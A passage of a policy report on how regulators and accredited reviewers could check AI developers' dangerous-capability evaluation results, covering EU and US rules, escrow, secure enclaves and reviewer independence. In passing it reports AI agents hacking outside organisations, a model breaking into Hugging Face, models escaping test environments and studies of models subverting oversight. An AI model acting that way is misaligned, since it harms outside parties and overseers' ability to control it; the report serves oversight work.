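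A regulator could choose the sample size from the gap between the score and the threshold for concern. The bread test's score was 47% and its threshold was 60%, so grading errors could hide a dangerous result only if at least 13 of the 53 failures should have been passes. A random sample of ten failures would include at least one of those 13 about 96% of the time. If the score had been 57%, three wrong grades among the 43 failures would be enough to hide a dangerous result, and the regulator would need to read 27 failures for a 95% chance of finding one of the three. Sampling only the failures makes sense when a developer claims its model lacks an ability, but the Code's five samples come from the whole evaluation, so some of them will usually be passes.

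One faulty record in a sample of five is compatible with a fault rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. The AI Office's right to ask for more samples is therefore the most valuable part of the measure, and the first five records are best used to decide where to look further.

One person would need about four weeks to read 29 transcripts at the rate estimated for Kapoor and colleagues' agent runs, almost six hours per transcript. The chairs who led the chapter's drafting urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. AI reviewers could do much of the first reading, and people could check what they flag.

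### Who draws the sample

Measure 7.3 requires random samples but doesn't specify who draws them or how, so the developer can draw them itself. If 10% of the records are faulty, 59% of random five-record samples will contain no fault, so a developer that kept redrawing until it got a clean sample would need fewer than two tries on average. The AI Office could not detect this from the five records it received.

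The sample can also be skewed without intent to deceive. Staff might draw only from runs that finished normally and leave out the crashes and cut-off attempts that a regulator most needs to see. They might also draw only from the final run of a test they had run several times.

The AI Office can avoid both problems by drawing the sample itself. The developer would first send a numbered list of every attempt, including crashed and discarded ones, with a cryptographic hash of each record to expose later changes. The AI Office would then pick numbers at random and ask for the matching records. Financial auditors choose their own samples for much the same reason. The AI Office could do this without a change to the Code by specifying the record numbers when it asks for additional samples. It would still miss any attempts that the developer left off the list.

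### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, says in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the questions covered security against model theft, outside evaluators' access and the monitoring of models after release. Only some developers of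 the most advanced models received them, because the Commission was already in close contact with others. A company that ignores a request gets a second one, and can then be fined.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as subjects of the Commission's inquiries, after their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, adds that the AI Office sent its requests because it found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

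None of these accounts mentions a request for item scores, or for more samples under Measure 7.3. The questions about outside evaluators come closest to such a request, since those evaluators may see records that the AI Office doesn't. But the Commission's dissatisfaction with voluntary documents suggests it will not always accept a developer's own summary.

The Act may also not cover every record. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether it applies to these incidents, and Euronews raises the same doubt about models that escape from a test environment. If the Act does not cover testing before release, the Commission would have a weaker claim to the records of a model that a developer tested but never sold. The drafters of the Code clearly meant it to apply before release, since signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's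 life, including its development.

### State and federal law in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the closest American counterpart. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not require per-item results or anything equivalent to the EU's five samples.

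A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

That duty to keep records applies only to information that a developer has cut from a document it published, so it has the least effect on reports drafted with little detail. If a developer writes only "the model scored 47%" in its report, it has redacted nothing, and the provision does not require it to keep the 100 records behind the score. If it had drafted a table of per-item results and then blacked it out, it would have to keep the table.

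SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Per-item records could become evidence in such a case, so a developer that expects to defend its claims has a practical reason to keep those records, even where the redaction rule doesn't apply.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their specific tests and results in enough detail for others to replicate the testing procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. The records would have preserved much of what a later reviewer needs, but developers would not have had to publish them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's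 law, so the original recording duty may not be in the version that takes effect in January 2027.

Congress has not passed a law that requires developers to hand over or publish the results of these evaluations.

### Official guidance for evaluators

Government guidance on evaluation is more technically detailed than these laws, but it is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces NIST AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft on automated tests of language models. The draft covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that test AI systems, and asked for comments until the end of March. Because the draft is voluntary, it gives outsiders no right to a developer's records.

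The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US, addresses disclosure more directly. Canada's industry department, ISED, published the guidance in a series of posts by network members. *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators be open by default and decide deliberately what to withhold. At a minimum, they should disclose the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results (including statistical uncertainty), and any conflicts of interest.

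The guidance distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough information to understand the results, but not enough to help with misuse. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, can receive more sensitive information under controls. Developers may need full details of a weakness to fix it. The first two audiences resemble the public and trusted tiers that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed for biology.

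The guidance also names three kinds of information that evaluators should consider withholding:

- **Hazardous datasets.** For tests of chemical, biological or cyber capability, evaluators can describe how they built and validated the dataset, and perhaps publish synthetic examples in place of real items.
- **Methods for getting round safeguards.** Evaluators can share these securely with the developer or a government institute.
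- **Items that could leak into training data.** Evaluators should keep some items secret as a control. The guidance leaves the number open but warns that only withholding a large proportion of the test greatly reduces the risk.

The guidance does not list item scores among the minimum disclosures or the three things to withhold. Its logic implies that evaluators should usually publish the scores under opaque identifiers, because they then reveal none of those three things. Scores from runs with safeguards on are an exception, since the guidance advises evaluators to analyse what readers could infer from the information they share.

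The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is technical guidance for outside evaluators who run automated tests. It describes summary statistics such as average accuracy as "insufficient on their own". Evaluators should keep full logs of the model's inputs, outputs and interactions with its environment, as well as the grader's logs if an AI model did the grading. They should also record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and the settings, and label each run as debugging, development or final. With those records, a later reviewer could re-grade the answers and check whether the evaluator had discarded any runs. The guidance is about keeping logs, not publishing them, and it leaves tests of AI agents mostly to other documents.

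It also warns evaluators not to improve their prompts on the same items they use for the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests setting aside a handful of items for exploration, using 70–80% for tuning and keeping only 20–30% for the reported result. This makes scores on short tests less precise. On a 100-item test, a score near 50% would rest on about 25 items, and its margin of error would be roughly 20 percentage points either way, instead of 10 if all 100 items counted. A developer that publishes item scores should therefore mark which items it used for tuning, so that outsiders can leave them out when they estimate the model's ability, and check whether the model did much better on them than on the rest.

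## Giving accredited reviewers the full results

Logs that only the developer can read don't help someone who doubts the developer. With escrow, the developer would deposit the full results with a custodian, who would let approved reviewers examine them under agreed rules without making them public. Several developers already show internal records to outsiders, but none of the arrangements described below guarantees reviewers the complete results of even one dangerous capability evaluation.

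### How an escrow could work

Larch, the invented developer, published a score for each of the 360 attempts at its agent tasks, along with three redacted transcripts. The other 357 transcripts stayed secret, so nobody outside could check the grading. An escrow could work as follows (the time limits are only suggestions):

1. Before testing, Larch sends the custodian a list of the planned evaluations, with the number of items, the attempts per item, the scoring rule and the score that would cause concern.
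2. During testing, the software numbers each attempt as it starts. When the attempt ends, it sends the custodian a hash of the record.
3. Before releasing the model, Larch deposits the items, reference answers, rubrics, settings, transcripts, scores and graders' reasons, including those for crashed and discarded attempts.
4. The custodian checks that every number has a record, that the hashes match, and that the scores add up to the published total.
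5. The custodian assigns two reviewers from an accredited list. Larch can object to a conflict of interest but can't choose the reviewers.
6. The reviewers work on the custodian's computers and take no records away.
7. Larch gets the draft report for 14 days. It can correct errors and ask for redactions in categories that everyone agreed on beforehand.
8. If the reviewers reject a redaction, an arbitrator decides within another 14 days. The report then comes out with Larch's reply attached.
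9. The custodian keeps the deposit for ten years and publishes the harmless parts once Larch has retired the test.

Outside review, draft reports, redaction rules and complaint routes already exist. The deposit with an outside custodian, the live list of attempts and the independent assignment of reviewers are still proposals.

A government body such as UK AISI or CAISI would be the obvious custodian for the hazardous biology results, because it can vet staff and handle sensitive material. A university or nonprofit could hold the rest. In a cheaper version, Larch would keep the records and give the custodian only the hashes. That would reduce the risk of leaks, but Larch could then delay or withdraw access.

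The hashes can't show that the records came from the right model. To check that, the custodian could run each of the 60 tasks once more. If the deposit shows a 40% pass rate but the real model passes 65%, the rerun should produce about 39 passes instead of 24, a gap far too large to be chance. The custodian would need the same model version, tools and safeguard settings.

The reviewers would re-grade responses, study item difficulty and look for omissions. Suppose Larch's model passed 144 of its 360 attempts and failed 216. The reviewers re-grade 60 randomly chosen failures and find that three should have passed. This suggests that about 11 of the 216 failures were misgraded and that the true score is 43%. The reviewers can also be 95% confident that no more than about 12% of the failures were misgraded, so the score is at most about 47.5%. If Larch's threshold is 55%, its claim still holds.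 The reviewers can publish all these numbers without revealing any tasks.

Reading those 60 transcripts would take one person about nine weeks, at almost six hours per transcript. Two reviewers could split the work, and each could also read some of the other's transcripts to measure how often they disagree.

### What outside reviewers can see today

The least demanding existing model is the STREAM standard's rule for withheld details, which relies on a third party to vouch for them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a government AI institute for this role and advise developers to print its statement in the model report. This takes little work, but the developer decides what to hand over, and the third party can vouch only for what it has seen.

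The closest known case to a review of per-item results came before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss-120b in 2025. OpenAI wanted to know whether criminals could make the model dangerous by retraining it, so it tried this itself. METR (2025) reviewed the method and received transcripts from tests of o4-mini, another model OpenAI had retrained in the same way. The experiments covered biological, chemical and cyber capabilities. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. One recommendation was to report which failures were refusals and which came from a lack of ability.

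METR does not say whether the transcripts covered every item. The review was also meant to improve OpenAI's method within 14 business days, not to verify a published score.

Embedded assessments give outside evaluators broader access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early examples. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the company Hugging Face. The evaluators couldn't query the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

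In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives more of the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

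OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for each in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Two of the four have also published their own accounts, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Arrangement | What reviewers can examine | Publication | Per-item results of dangerous capability tests? |
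|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM attestation | Details the developer withholds from its report | Third party's statement in the model report | Possible, not required |
| METR's gpt-oss review, 2025 | Draft paper, description of training data, test transcripts | OpenAI had to approve it | Some transcripts; unclear whether complete |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors use | No veto; narrow redactions | Probably within reach, not promised |
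| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from one large training run | OpenAI can redact confidential information | No, the subject is misaligned behaviour |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Selected models, training data, evaluation results, monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions | No, the subject is whether models subvert oversight |
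| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, many past transcripts | Own editorial control, but redactions and no results on internal-only models | No, the subject is deception and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Findings as the work progresses | No |

OpenAI's assessors will mostly study whether models behave badly, rather than what they can do, but their access would still be a useful precedent for an escrow. If OpenAI can safely let Transluce read many alignment transcripts, it could do the same for its hacking tests, and for biology tests with reviewers who have the right clearance.

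### Accrediting the reviewers

No organisation accredits people to assess dangerous AI capabilities. The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that this is no reason to wait. The first firms to attest to other companies' controls had no accreditation either. Criteria and accrediting bodies came later, after customers had refused to rely on sellers' own claims.

There are some rules for outside evaluators. Anthropic wants its evaluators to have expertise in testing the most advanced models, including how such tests go wrong, and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations in its AEF-1 standard, including enough technical access for the question at hand. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. The standard helps readers judge an assessment,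 but it doesn't certify the evaluators' competence.

Other schemes cover related work. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify how organisations manage AI. The British government's 2025 roadmap for AI assurance favoured professional certification as a starting point. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, the Illinois law SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. An auditor could do this without reading any transcripts.

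Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose a common vocabulary for access. Their paper, from January, separates access to the model, information about it, and time, then combines them into three levels:

- AL1: evaluators can query the model and read its outputs, with minimal information about it.
- AL2: evaluators get limited access to the model's internals and substantial information.
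- AL3: evaluators get full access to the internals, can retrain the model, and receive comprehensive information.

They think the levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU Code of Practice. An escrow should instead set the parts of each level separately. A reviewer who re-grades old answers needs the full records but hardly any access to the model, so AL1 would give too little and AL3 would expose secrets for no benefit. Reviewers also need enough time. The same paper notes that Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

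An accrediting body could test competence by giving applicants 100 harmless transcripts with 20 planted faults, such as wrong grades, hidden refusals and broken tools. An applicant who found 16 would have a detection rate of 80%, which readers could use to interpret that person's later reports. The body would also need to check each applicant's security, investments, recent employment and personal ties, and to remove reviewers who performed badly or leaked.

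### The precedent of clinical trial data

Drug companies once kept the records of individual trial participants private, much as AI developers now do with transcripts. The Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project, which Yale University started in 2011, gives other researchers controlled access to such records. In 2014 Johnson & Johnson gave the project authority to decide who could use data from the company's trials.

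A researcher sends YODA a proposal with a scientific question and an analysis plan. The company checks whether it holds the data and can share it, and YODA decides whether to approve the proposal. The researcher then signs an agreement, analyses anonymised records on a secure remote system and exports only the results. YODA posts the proposals publicly and expects researchers to publish what they find.

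It has received several hundred requests and approved most of them. Fewer publications have resulted, partly because such analyses can take years. Most users have new medical questions rather than doubts about the original result.

YODA's first project did check a company's claims. The device maker Medtronic paid Yale $2.5 million to arrange two independent reviews of its bone-growth product used in spinal surgery, but did not choose the analysts or control their conclusions. In 2013 the reviewers reported little or no benefit over a conventional bone graft, and some evidence of extra harm.

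The best-known reanalysis to overturn a published result is that of Study 329, although its data came from GlaxoSmithKline and not through YODA. The trial gave 275 adolescents with major depression paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo. In 2001 the original researchers described paroxetine as generally well tolerated and effective.

Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues reanalysed the trial in *Restoring Study 329* (2015). They found that scores on the main depression scale had improved by 10.7 points with paroxetine, 9.0 with imipramine and 9.1 with the placebo, and that the differences were not statistically significant. They also found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour in the paroxetine group. The original paper had labelled some of these events "emotional lability", so readers of its tables alone could not have recognised them.

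That label had the same effect as a wrong grade in an AI test. To find the mistake, someone had to go back to the individual records and classify them again. The case report forms ran to about 77,000 pages, which the researchers had to read through a remote screen. They spent roughly 1,000 hours on about a third of the forms.

The correction came 14 years after the original paper. Doctors were still prescribing paroxetine then, but an AI model may be obsolete within a year, so a review that depends on a researcher applying for access would usually come too late. Ebrahim and colleagues (2014) found only 37 published reanalyses of trial data, few of them by entirely independent teams. Thirteen reached a different conclusion from the original paper. An AI escrow should therefore assign and pay reviewers for important evaluations, and also accept applications from others.

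### Analysis without seeing the items

For checks that don't require a person to read the records, the reviewer can write a program to be run on them and receive only the result. For the bread test, the program could convert every temperature to Celsius, grade the answers again and report how many scores changed.

A secure enclave makes this safer. It is a protected part of a processor that encrypts its memory, so even the computer's owner can't normally read it. The developer and reviewer first agree on the program and what it may output. The hardware then signs a statement identifying the program it has loaded. The developer checks that signature and supplies the key to the encrypted records. The program then runs, and the enclave releases the agreed output.

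OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has tried a similar arrangement with UK AISI and Anthropic. They aimed to run an evaluation without showing the model to the evaluator or the test to the model's owner. The pilot used a small public model as a stand-in, so it demonstrated the procedure but produced no findings about a leading model. In an earlier project for the Christchurch Call, an international initiative against online extremism, OpenMined let outside researchers study recommendation systems at LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion by sending code, without receiving the underlying data.

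Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues caution that these tools are still burdensome. Enclaves, for instance, require all parties to be online at the same time. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have also repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves. And a program finds only what its author thought to look for. OpenAI's staff discovered the "single_true" label by reading transcripts, and probably no one would have written a search for it beforehand.

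Cryptography can prove that a developer added up the scores correctly. For each item, the developer publishes a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope:

C = gˢ · hʳ

Here s is the score (0 or 1), r is a secret random number, and g and h are fixed public values in a suitable mathematical system. Nobody can work out s from C, because either score could produce C with some value of r. The developer can't change s later without solving a problem that cryptographers consider infeasible.

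Multiplying the commitments adds the hidden scores. For the bread test, the developer would publish 100 commitments, the total of 47, and R, the sum of the random numbers. Anyone could multiply the commitments and check that the product is g⁴⁷ · hᴿ. The developer would also have to prove that each hidden score is 0 or 1, since otherwise it could lower the total by including a score of −10.

This calculation takes little compute, but it proves only that the arithmetic is correct. The total would still be 47 if the grader had marked five right answers wrong. A more ambitious proof would show that a particular secret model produced the responses. Researchers have built such proofs for small models, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think the methods need to become more efficient to work reliably on large computations.

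### How two averages reveal one item

Even harmless-looking results can leak a score when someone combines them. If Aₙ is the average over n items, and Aₙ₊₁ is the average after adding one more, the new item's score is:

s = (n + 1) · Aₙ₊₁ − n · Aₙ

Suppose one reviewer reports that the model passed 46.46% of 99 items, and another reports that it passed 47% of the same items plus one more. Those scores correspond to 46 and 47 passes, so the model passed the extra item. Rounding the scores to 46% and 47% doesn't hide this, because 46 out of 99 and 47 out of 100 are still the only counts that fit.

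The leak matters when readers know that the extra item concerned a particular dangerous technique. It is worse if reviewers can write their own programs, because a program could count the items whose reference answer is option A. Running it on 99 items, and then on the same 99 plus one more, would show whether A was the answer to the added item.

Even if the custodian refuses to release totals for any two groups that differ by fewer than ten items, someone could still work out a single item's score. Suppose X, Y and Z are separate groups of ten items. Someone who has the totals for X and Y together, X and Z together, and Y and Z together can add them up and halve the sum to get the total for all 30 items. Subtracting that from the total for the same 30 items plus one more gives the extra item's score, although any two of the four groups used differ by at least 11 items.

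The simplest remedy is to set one list of permitted results before testing and give it to every reviewer. Any other result needs approval from the custodian, who first checks it against everything already released.

Another remedy is to add random noise to each total. Differential privacy is a formal version of this. With a setting of ε = 0.5, changing one item's score alters the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e⁰·⁵, or about 1.65. For a count of passes, the usual noise would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 items. That is 0.28 percentage points on a test with 1,000 items and 7 points on one with 40. An error of 7 points is too much for a score near a safety threshold. The custodian must also limit the number of noisy results, because someone who collects enough of them can average out the noise.

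### Whether the public can rely on the reviewers

Developers choose their outside reviewers and sometimes pay them. Reviewers who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient, even if they are unpaid or their pay doesn't depend on the results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers compensation to all its assessors and never makes it depend on the results. Transluce declined payment for its pilot. METR took no payment for its recent work at Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

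An experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, suggests how to fix this. The factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For some factories, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. An escrow could use the same three measures, with every developer paying into the fund. The evidence is indirect, since smokestack emissions are easier to measure than a model's ability to help with a weapon.

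Money is only one source of influence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that METR is not, because it has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also points to METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A larger pool of reviewers and random assignment would reduce the influence of social ties. Depositing the records with a custodian would weaken the threat of revocation, because the custodian would already have them when a dispute began.

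The scope of a review may also be too narrow. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

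An escrow would have the same weakness if the developer left a test out of the original list. Employees are most likely to know about an omission, so the custodian should have a confidential channel for them to report missing tests or runs.

Secrecy agreements have sometimes limited what reviewers can tell the public. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing, and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. After the gpt-oss review, OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to differences between a draft and the published paper. METR removed it and disclosed the removal, but did not change its conclusions. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

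Newer agreements are more open, but reviewers still can't always show their evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories it announced in October, after METR had begun the work in August. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered an exercise with four companies, opens with a statement that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions marked in the text.

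Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend giving developers only a narrow right to redact, leaving editorial control with the evaluator and publishing detailed reports at least quarterly. They would send serious unresolved disputes to the company's board or another oversight body and, if that failed, to a government agency. Transluce can already complain to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. This is useful, but the committee is part of the organisation under review.

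Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix findings before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a weakness that an attacker could exploit. A wrong grade or a missing run doesn't create that danger, so reviewers should be able to report it as soon as the developer has had a chance to correct mistakes in the draft.

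The shortage of qualified people may be harder to solve. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff more than eleven weeks, and it covered only one question at one company. Reviewers who understand both AI tests and dangerous biology are probably even scarcer. Custodians can save human reviewers' time by starting with evaluations whose scores are close to a threshold and using AI reviewers for the first reading. They can also split the work, so that a virologist grades answers without auditing the software.

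Each additional reader could leak the results. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and list safeguards from other industries, including temporary accounts, records of every file opened, staff screening and supervised reading rooms. They also warn that someone who works with several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge between them. Waiting periods before a reviewer joins a competitor would reduce that risk. For the most hazardous answers, a developer could let one cleared expert grade the full text and show the other reviewer only the scores.

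Even after a perfect review, most people will see only a summary. Confidential access can at least expose a summary that says too little, as happened with Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. Publicly, Anthropic said AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called an overall factor above two plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

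METR could make this comparison because it had read both versions. Confidential reviewers see varying amounts of material. The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February report, included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Reviewers can make a summary easier to trust by publishing numbers that others can check for consistency. Larch's reviewers, for example, should state how many failures they sampled, how many grades they would change, and the highest score the evidence allows. If the two reviewers disagree, they should publish both conclusions.
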